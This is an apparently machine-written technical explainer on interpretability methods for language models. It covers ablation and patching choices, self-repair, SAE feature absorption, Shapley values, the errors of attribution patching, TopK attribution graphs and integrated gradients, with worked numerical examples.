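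Li and Janson found a similar effect when looking for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In causal tracing, the researcher hides the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the original output of some layers and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back. The original method hides the subject by adding random noise. With noise, the best window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% of the probability, and windows centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When Li and Janson instead replaced the subject with a trained constant, the best window recovered 42.6% and the windows centered on layers 15 to 23 averaged only 1.7%, which made the difference between layers much clearer.

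Optimal ablation requires training a separate constant for every component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the task mean and trains it for up to 1,000 steps. A constant fitted to the task's prompts also preserves whatever part of the component's output is the same on all of them. Optimal ablation therefore misses a head that gives the same output on every IOI prompt, even if the model can't do the task without it. Patching misses it too, as do mean and resample ablation over those prompts, but zero ablation detects it. The head belongs on the list if we want to know what makes the model do the task at all, but not if we only want to know what makes it pick Mary over John.

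Li and Janson also use hand-built circuits as evidence for their method. When they ablated everything outside the circuit by the older methods, search algorithms found smaller IOI circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one. They take this to mean that the older methods had penalized a good circuit for spoofing. That seems plausible, but it assumes that the hand-built circuit was nearly right.

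### When other components compensate

Even a perfect replacement value would leave a problem, because a feature's effect depends on which other features are present. Two small models can illustrate this. Each has inputs $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and removing an input sets it to 0.

| Output | Loss from removing $a$ | Loss from removing $b$ | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
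| $a \times b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first model, the maximum, either input is enough by itself, so single ablation scores both at zero and a cutoff removes both from the list. In the second, the product, the output needs both inputs, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice the actual output. The interaction is the loss from removing both inputs together minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. It is +1 for the maximum and −1 for the product. With more features, there can also be interactions among three or more, and single ablations can't detect these either.

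GPT-2 small behaves much like the first model on IOI. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues had identified eight other heads as their backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual ablations added together. To check that the backups were compensating for the loss, Gong and colleagues held them at their original outputs after removing the name movers, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

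When one part of a network is removed, later parts can compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it in a language model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards spare capacity.

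Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common the effect is on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside anything later components do with it. If later components didn't react, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount. Self-repair is the shortfall:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

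If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and found self-repair for many heads in later layers across several model families. It was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens the rest of the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

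Circuit research can often tolerate this. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component is in or out, and that a few components are far more important than the rest. A head that loses half its apparent effect will often still be above the cutoff. The problem is more serious for borderline components and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete, such as IOI, which is the source of much of the field's evidence.

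### Why removal has less effect than expected

Some of the repair is a by-product of normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final activations by a number $S$ proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so $S$ falls to some $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer with nothing downstream except this division, Rushing and Nanda derive

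$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. At a ratio of 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.2, so a helpful head looks harmful. For one head in a small model, the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of the tokens they examined with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization fixed while ablating.

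Researchers have not settled how much of the repair comes from normalization. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but advise against treating the figure as precise. When Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed, the IOI backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalization. Their low figure doesn't contradict the others, because their main intervention swaps an activation for its value on the opposite prompt, which may not shrink the total much.

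Another part of self-repair comes from components that were working against the removed one. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component that reads from it subtracts 0.7, removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has taken over the missing component's function. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of a name the model is already likely to predict. When the name movers were ablated, these two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair because they had less to suppress.

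Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and varied those neurons' dose $\lambda$ in steps. They then measured how much each of 81 downstream units supported the correct verdict. If a unit were a backup that switches on in an emergency, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead it followed roughly a straight line,

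$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

for 68 of the 81 units between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$. In 52 of them $\gamma$ was negative, so their support for the verdict rose steadily as the main neurons' signal fell. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

There is still little evidence for a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and apart from IOI they studied only one task at one token. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with a gradual response, since the IOI backups already contributed something in the intact model and contributed more with each name mover removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information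 from the prompt in Pythia-410M, one at a time. The net response of the backups grew, while copy suppression almost disappeared. But when the experimenters blocked only the direct input from the removed heads to selected backup heads, those backups barely responded. A direct connection therefore can't explain the whole effect in that model.

Looking in the intact model for backups, features that matter only once another is removed, is risky, and Gong and colleagues prove that in some cases finding them this way is impossible. For example, suppose the output is $a + (1-a)b$, the model ignores a third input $c$, and all three inputs are 1. Inputs $b$ and $c$ have the same activation and zero gradient, and removing either one alone doesn't change the output. But once $a$ is removed, the output depends only on $b$.

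Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore scores each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. On IOI, it separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.5 for chance. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the AUC to about 0.40, so the method was responding to the name movers in particular. However, the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. Results on other mechanisms were much weaker. The scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

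### One concept, several latents

SAEs add a problem unrelated to compensation. The dictionary may have no single latent for the concept the researcher is testing. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. Their prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then asked for the first letter of a new word. The output metric was the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the other 25. They trained a linear probe to detect each first letter in the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then looked for latents that detected the same letter.

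Sometimes the concept had split between latents. One SAE had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious obstacle, because both latents are easy to find and label. But splitting lowers importance scores that are averaged over prompts. Suppose ten latents each cover a different tenth of the words, and ablating the active one has an effect of 1. Each latent then averages 0.1, and a cutoff of 0.2 drops all ten, even though removing them together would have an effect of 1 on every prompt.

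Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE at layer 3, latent 6,510 looked like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". Another latent, 1,085, fired on variants of "short". Its direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" probe as latent 6,510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

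Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. On "short", latent 1,085 had by far the largest effect on the spelling answer. When they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. The latent mattered for spelling because it had absorbed the general concept.

Absorption happens because training pushes the SAE to use few latents. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $d$ the direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. On "short" the activation contains $s + d$. Two separate latents would each fire with strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along $(s + d)/\sqrt{2}$ reproduces the same activation with a strength of about 1.41. The training penalty on total strength therefore favors the merged latent, as does a penalty on the number of active latents. Both options reproduce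 the activation exactly, so reconstruction error doesn't favor separate latents. In a toy SAE with four known features, absorption appeared when one feature fired only alongside another, but not when they fired independently.

Ranking latents by ablation gives a misleading list in this case. Ablating latent 6,510, the general "starts with S" latent, does nothing on "short" because it is already at zero. Ablating latent 1,085 has a large effect, but its label is "short", so a reader could easily conclude that the model spells this word by recognizing it. Averaging over all words starting with S understates the general latent's importance and spreads the rest of the effect across latents for individual words. A better test would remove the "starts with S" direction from the whole activation, whichever latents carry it. This requires a probe, and therefore labeled examples, which are easier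 to get for spelling than for a concept like deception.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They counted a case only if the usual latents did not activate at all and one other latent had a much larger ablation effect than the rest, so they probably missed many partial cases. Their measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because attention has by then moved the spelling information to the last token, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

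### Sharing credit with Shapley values

One common answer to redundancy is to remove features in many different combinations. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, does this with a fixed set of weights. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ keep their real values. Feature $i$ gets

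$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in output when feature $i$ is restored, if all features are first removed and then restored one by one in a random order. In any order, the changes add up to the difference in output between the intact model and the model with every feature removed, so the Shapley values do too.

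With two inputs there are two equally likely orders. For $\max(a, b)$, restoring $a$ first raises the output by 1, and restoring it second adds nothing. For $a \times b$, restoring it first adds nothing and restoring it second adds 1. In both models, each input gets

$$\phi_a = \phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This fixes both earlier faults. The redundant inputs no longer score zero, and the scores of the inputs to the product no longer add up to twice the output.

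The exact calculation is infeasible for most networks. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, combinations. Researchers therefore sample random orders and average the changes, which is unbiased but slow. If a head's contribution is 0 in half the orders and 1 in the other half, as in the examples above, the average over 100 orders is typically off by about 0.05, and reducing the error to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders. Each order gives a sample for every head but needs about 144 runs of the model, so 100 orders take about 14,400 runs per prompt, compared with 144 for ablating each head once. The number of runs also grows with the number of features.

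Shapley values also have the replacement-value problem, probably in a worse form. In a random order, on average half of the other features are missing when a given feature is restored. Much of a head's score therefore comes from a model that is missing dozens of other heads and may no longer do the task at all. Li and Janson note that Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which computed Shapley values for individual neurons, replaced missing values with averages. Averages disrupt the network less than zeros do, but many averages at once can still form a combination that never occurs in normal use.

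Shapley values don't help with absorption either. On "short", the "starts with S" latent has an activation of zero, so restoring it changes nothing, regardless of the order in which latents are restored. Its Shapley value on that prompt is therefore zero, the same as its ablation score.

### Filling in correlated features

Researchers have long disagreed about what $v(S)$ should mean when features are correlated. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal, either (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and its output is $x_1$. We want to explain its output at (1, 1), which is 1. The expected output with both inputs missing is 0.5, so the two inputs share the remaining 0.5 of credit.

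The marginal approach fills in a missing input by drawing from its overall distribution, ignoring the inputs that are present. Knowing $x_2$ then doesn't help, so $x_1$ scores 0.5 and $x_2$ scores 0. The conditional approach draws the missing input from its distribution given the inputs that are present. Since $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, knowing either input is as good as knowing both, and each scores 0.25.

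The case for the marginal approach is that the model never uses $x_2$, so a method for explaining the model should give it nothing. A developer who edited the model's handling of $x_2$ on the strength of a score of 0.25 would be wasting their time. The case against it is that it tests the model on inputs that don't occur. Change the output to

$$x_1 + 10\,x_1(1 - x_2).$$

On both pairs that occur, this formula equals $x_1$. But the marginal approach also evaluates the model at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, where the output is 11. The marginal scores become 3 for $x_1$ and −2.5 for $x_2$, while the conditional scores stay at 0.25 each. The marginal scores correctly describe the formula, but we can learn very little from them about how the model behaves on real data.

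The marginal approach seems more useful for parts inside a network, though neither approach is right for every purpose. Internal activations are often deterministic functions of one another, as Li and Janson point out. A few heads' activations may be enough to work out most of the others, and a conditional fill-in would then restore a missing head almost exactly. Credit would spread to any component that carries enough information about the prompt, including ones that the output never depends on. Ablation was supposed to avoid this confusion between activity and dependence. Conditional values are also hard to compute, because they require estimating the distribution of the missing activations given every possible set of the others. Resample ablation with independently drawn values is a marginal fill-in, with the same risk of impossible combinations. Counterfactual ablation is a partial compromise,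 since the matched prompt keeps most of the original's content.

Even with this choice settled, a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of removing one feature. The inputs to the maximum and the inputs to the product all score one half, but removing one input leaves the output unchanged in the first model and reduces it to zero in the second. Averaging over orders gives the same score in both cases because a Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved, whether they are substitutes or depend on each other. For a developer who wants to delete a single head, the relevant measure is therefore its ablation score, computed with the replacement value that the edited model will actually have. If the developer is deleting other heads too, the relevant measure is the effect of removing them all together.

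## Estimating removal effects from gradients

Ablation and patching need a separate run of the model for every feature. That is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for finer units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers can skip most SAE latents, because a latent that is inactive on both prompts can't have a patching effect. But if 50 latents fire at each token in each of 32 layers, two prompts of 1,000 tokens could still differ in up to 3.2 million latent activations, each needing its own run. Averaging over 100 pairs of prompts would take 100 times as many runs.

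Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with one gradient calculation. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

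### One backward pass for every feature

Let $F(a)$ be the output metric as a function of one feature's activation $a$. Patching changes the activation by $\delta$. A Taylor expansion splits the true effect into terms that depend on the starting point:

$$\underbrace{F(a+\delta) - F(a)}_{\text{true effect}} = \underbrace{\nabla F(a)\cdot\delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \cdots$$

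Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. For a single number, the estimate is the slope at the starting point times the change in the activation. For a vector, such as a head's output, it is the sum of these products over the entries. If a latent with direction $d$ goes from strength $z$ to $z'$, the estimate is $(z'-z)\,(d\cdot\nabla F)$. Setting $z'=0$ estimates the effect of zero ablation, which needs no second prompt.

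One backward pass is enough because every patch starts from the same unpatched run. The pass works back through the layers from the output metric, computing the metric's gradient with respect to each activation. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the changes in activation. The method takes three passes per pair of prompts, however many features there are.

The same method works for the connections between components, usually called edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that a component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs. All the edges into that component therefore share one gradient, so a single backward pass is enough to estimate the effects of removing edges too.

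Because the estimate is linear, the score of an attention layer is exactly the sum of the scores of its heads. Nanda counts this as an advantage, and it makes results easy to break down by head. But it also means the estimated effect of removing two heads from the same layer is always the sum of their separate estimates, so attribution patching can't detect interactions between them.

### The gradient alone is a different score

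Some methods rank features by gradient alone, without multiplying by the change in activation. The gradient measures sensitivity to a feature, but not how much the feature's activation changes. Suppose one latent has a gradient of 5 and its activation differs by 0.01 between the two prompts, while another has a gradient of 0.2 and differs by 10. The estimated effects are 0.05 and 2. Ranking by gradient puts the first latent on top, although the second has 40 times the estimated effect on this pair of prompts.

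Gradients also depend on units. If we double a latent's activations and halve its direction vector, the network computes the same thing, but the gradient with respect to the latent's activation is half as large. The product of the gradient and the change in activation stays the same.

The gradient alone is still useful for steering, because it gives a first guess at the effect of turning on a latent that is currently off. Attribution patching gives such a latent a score of zero, since its activation is zero on both prompts.

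Both scores fail if the metric is flat at the starting point. Some circuit searches use KL divergence to measure how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. This divergence is zero before any intervention and can't be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching from there would give every feature a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics such as the logit difference.

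### Saturation

A feature can have the same problem even when the metric is well chosen. Consider

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and stays at 1 from then on. Suppose $x$ is 2 and we set it to 0. The gradient at 2 is 0, so the estimate is $0 \times (-2) = 0$. The true change is $f(0) - f(2) = -1$. The whole output depends on this feature, and attribution patching gives it no credit. Every higher derivative at 2 is also zero, so adding more Taylor terms around the same point would not help. One remedy is integrated gradients, which average the slope over the whole path from 2 to 0.

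If we instead start at 0 and move $x$ to 2, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 2, while the true change is 1. A researcher who patches clean values into the corrupted run may therefore find a feature that another researcher, patching the other way, scores at zero. This error is bias in the sense of the first section, and more prompts won't remove it if the feature is saturated on all of them.

Attention heads contain a smooth version of this function. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can look at, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, that token's weight follows an S-shaped curve,

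$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ is the token's score minus a constant set by the other tokens' scores. Suppose $s$ is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 8 is $w(1-w)$, or about 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003. The true drop is about 260 times larger. Starting from the corrupted prompt, the slope is 0.105 and the predicted rise is 1.05, which is too high by only a fifth.

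Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching in Pythia-12B, using a pair of prompts in which the model names the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. They patched every query, key, value and head output, and compared the ranking by true effect with the ranking that attribution patching estimated. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were keys and queries whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. A head's output comes after that head's own softmax, so a score for the output avoids that softmax, but the effect still passes through the softmax functions of later heads.

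### Effects that nearly cancel

A feature can affect the output directly and indirectly, through later components. When the two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in either can change the score substantially. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. The following table shows how the score changes when the gradient gives the correct direct effect but the wrong indirect effect.

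| Error in the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% too small | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10% too large | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20% too large | −1.08 | −0.08 |

When a feature's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, an error of 10% in one of them can nearly double the score or almost erase it, and an error of 20% can reverse its sign. Self-repair probably makes such cases more common, because later components that compensate for a missing feature produce an indirect effthat opposes the direct one.

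To check that cancellation was causing misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Among neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. They then looked at the three most underrated neurons among those that rose back up the ranking when they disrupted the cancellation. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

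Unlike saturation, this failure depends on a near-tie, which tends to disappear when the prompt changes. Kramár and colleagues found that correcting for the failure helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs. They also took the absolute value of each pair's estimate before averaging, so that positive effects on some prompts wouldn't cancel negative ones on others, but this also stops random errors from cancelling. If a feature has no effect and its estimates are +0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the other half, its average absolute score stays at 0.1 no matter how many prompts we add.

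### How far off the estimates are

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true removal effects for the edges of a small model that completes Python docstrings (the descriptions that programmers attach to functions). The match was fairly weak, with the estimates explaining 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and a best-fit line with a slope of 0.531.

They take the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That is a fair description of edges with large estimates, but perhaps not of edges in general. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27}$, or about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the true and estimated effects were about equally spread out. An edge with a very large estimate usually has a smaller true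 effect because error inflated the estimate. This matters when applying a cutoff, which keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

For one of the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the edge's activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value and plotted the metric. The curve was concave, rising fastest at the start, so the initial slope overstated the total rise. For example, the curve $2\lambda - \lambda^2$ has a slope of 2 at $\lambda = 0$ but rises only from 0 to 1 by $\lambda = 1$, so a linear estimate is double the true change. Two other outliers also had concave curves, and all three edges came from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the input. Syed and colleagues suggest this happens because a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input, since a point halfway between the vectors for two words doesn't represent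 any word.

Nanda found similar results for IOI in GPT-2 small. The approximation was good for head outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers. It was bad for the first MLP layer, which in this model seems to act as an extension of the embeddings. It was also bad for the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, because replacing the whole stream at some position is a much larger change than replacing one head's contribution, and a linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes.

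Normalization seemed a likely source of attribution patching's error on the residual stream, because it isn't linear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small to work without its normalization layers. Attribution patching of the residual stream was no more accurate in that model than in the original, or in a copy fine-tuned with normalization left in. So at least in this model, most of the error must come from something else.

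Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in larger models, with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error of the estimates by the range of the true effects.

| Task | Models tested | Error, from best model to worst |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 15% to 22% |
| Greater-than (completing a span of years with a later year) | 4 | 7% to 44% |
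| Factual recall | 5 | 42% to 69% |

The rows are hard to compare because the contrasting prompts differ between tasks. The IOI prompts swap a name, while those for the other two tasks replace a word with a random token, which may change the activations more. Still, the error on factual recall was 42% or more in every model, which is a good reason not to read attribution scores as effect sizes.

Attribution patching may be accurate in one kind of model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with real patching on $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, and found no significant correlation between their results (r = 0.089). For changes to directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, while real patching gave a negative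 effect.

### Why a poor estimate can give a useful ranking

Despite this weak match, Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching did better at recovering circuits than ACDC, an automated search that removes edges one at a time, runs the model after each removal, and leaves an edge out if the output hardly changes. They tested both methods on three tasks, IOI, greater-than and docstrings, for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand. Across all possible cutoffs, the edges ranked by attribution patching matched the hand-built circuit better on two of the tasks, and ACDC matched it better on the third.

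Matching a hand-built circuit is a different test from predicting the effect of a patch, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are imperfect. But a poor estimate of an edge's effect can also be good enough, because it only has to put the edge on the right side of the cutoff. Circuit research can often tolerate self-repair for the same reason. Suppose five edges have the following effects.

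| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 | Edge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Estimate | 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Edge 1's estimate is half its true effect, edge 2's is three times its true effect, and two pairs of edges are in the wrong order. The top two edges are still correct because the gap between the large effects and the small ones is bigger than the errors.

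On Gemma-2-2B's factual recall, the estimated effects were also wrong in size but mostly in the right order. The error in size was 52%, but Zhang and Wang report a Kendall correlation of 0.72 between the true and estimated rankings of heads, which means that about 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. This was the highest correlation in their tests. The lowest was 0.35, on Pythia-410M, which means that about 68% of pairs were in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

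The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Most scores in such a model are fairly close, but a list of the most important components can still omit one whose effect is badly underestimated. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. Zhang and Wang give the example of a layer 4 head that responds to repeated tokens, which ranked 7th by true effect. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have dropped a head that other circuit work had already identified.

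This suggests using attribution patching to decide what to test, then actually patching the highest-ranked features. Nanda recommends this, as do Kramár and colleagues. Features that scored too high do little harm, because checking them takes only one run per feature. Features that scored too low are a more serious problem because nobody tests them. Attribution patching does well by this standard. Kramár and colleagues counted the runs needed to find the most important components in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed far fewer runs than patching in random order, and also beat methods that patch components in groups. It was only somewhat less efficient on an unrelated pair of prompts drawn from ordinary text.

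Nanda also points out a case in which the error might help. When a head has backups, they adjust nonlinearly, so the gradient at the starting point can still indicate that the head is important even if patching it has little total effect. The score is then a wrong estimate of the patching effect, but arguably closer to what the researcher wanted to know.

### When the next layer selects different latents

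Besides changes in the model's output, researchers use the gradient to predict how zeroing one latent changes the latents in the next layer. They draw the results as an attribution graph, with latents as points and predicted effects as the lines between them. TopK SAEs create another problem for these predictions, because a small change in encoder scores can alter which $k$ latents have nonzero strength.

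Suppose $k$ is 2 and three latents in the next layer have encoder scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the first two are selected. Zeroing a latent in the earlier layer lowers the second score to 2.8 and leaves the others unchanged. The third latent is now selected instead of the second, so the second's strength drops from 3.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second latent's strength falls only to 2.8 and the third's stays at 0. It misses nearly all of the change in the latents' strengths, even though it predicts every encoder score correctly.

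The preprint *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each trained on neighboring layers of a Pythia model with 70 or 160 million parameters. Zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in strength. Reducing a latent's strength by a tenth changed the selection less often, in 19–25% of cases.

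The paper scores each prediction by dividing the size of its error by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. On the main pair of SAEs, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739, not much better than predicting no change. The proposed alternative adds the predicted change to every latent's encoder score, including those not currently selected, and then reapplies the TopK rule. This cut the median error to 0.121. On a pair of SAEs without a TopK rule, where latent strengths rise smoothly from zero, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. The main source of the error is therefore TopK's hard cutoff rather than SAEs in general.

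Selecting again didn't help when many latents changed at once. With all 16 active latents zeroed together, its error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. It also didn't save time in small jobs. For 48 interventions at one token, the new method took 10.3 milliseconds on a data-center graphics processor, while rerunning the layer took 2.93 milliseconds and gave the exact answer.

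In a test on subject–verb agreement, the paper put each method's predicted latents back into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change the intervention actually caused. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 for selecting again, 0.146 for the standard graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. It is surprising that selecting again did worse than predicting no change, because it had predicted the latents much better than the standard graph.

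The SAE's error, the part of the activation it leaves out, explains this. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps, but the model's activation may have moved only slightly. The latents that entered or left, taken alone, produced a larger change than the model's own, and the median ratio for each pair of SAEs was between 1.25 and 1.72. In the real model, a change in the error cancels the excess. The test held the error fixed, so the full jump reached the output.

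The result comes from one task in a very small model, but the distinction it relies on is general. A switch between two latents is partly a change in how the SAE represents the activation. Researchers who want to know which latents will turn on or off need to predict that switch. But to score the earlier latent by its effect on the output, they can compute the gradient through the model's own layers, bypassing the second SAE, so the switch doesn't affect the calculation.

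## Averaging gradients to reduce noise and saturation

A gradient describes a model at a single point, so it can be misleading. The output may be flat at that point but change a lot further away, which is called saturation. The gradient may also be completely different at a nearby input that looks identical to a person, which makes the scores noisy. Averaging gradients over several points can help with either problem, depending on which points are used. Integrated gradients mainly addresses saturation by averaging along the path between a baseline and the input, while SmoothGrad addresses noise by averaging over points close to the input.

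### Averaging along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients as a way to score input variables. For an output metric $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, variable $i$ gets

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the variable moved.

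Averaging gradients along a path gives the correct score for the clipped function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. If we divide the path from 0 to 2 into four equal pieces and take the gradient at the middle of each, we get 1 at 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 at 1.25 and 1.75. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the actual change in $f$ between 0 and 2.

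With several variables, the scores always add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

By the chain rule, as $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over variables of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the gradient for variable $i$. Integrating this rate along the path gives the total change in output. Integrating each term separately gives that variable's score, so the scores add up to the total change.

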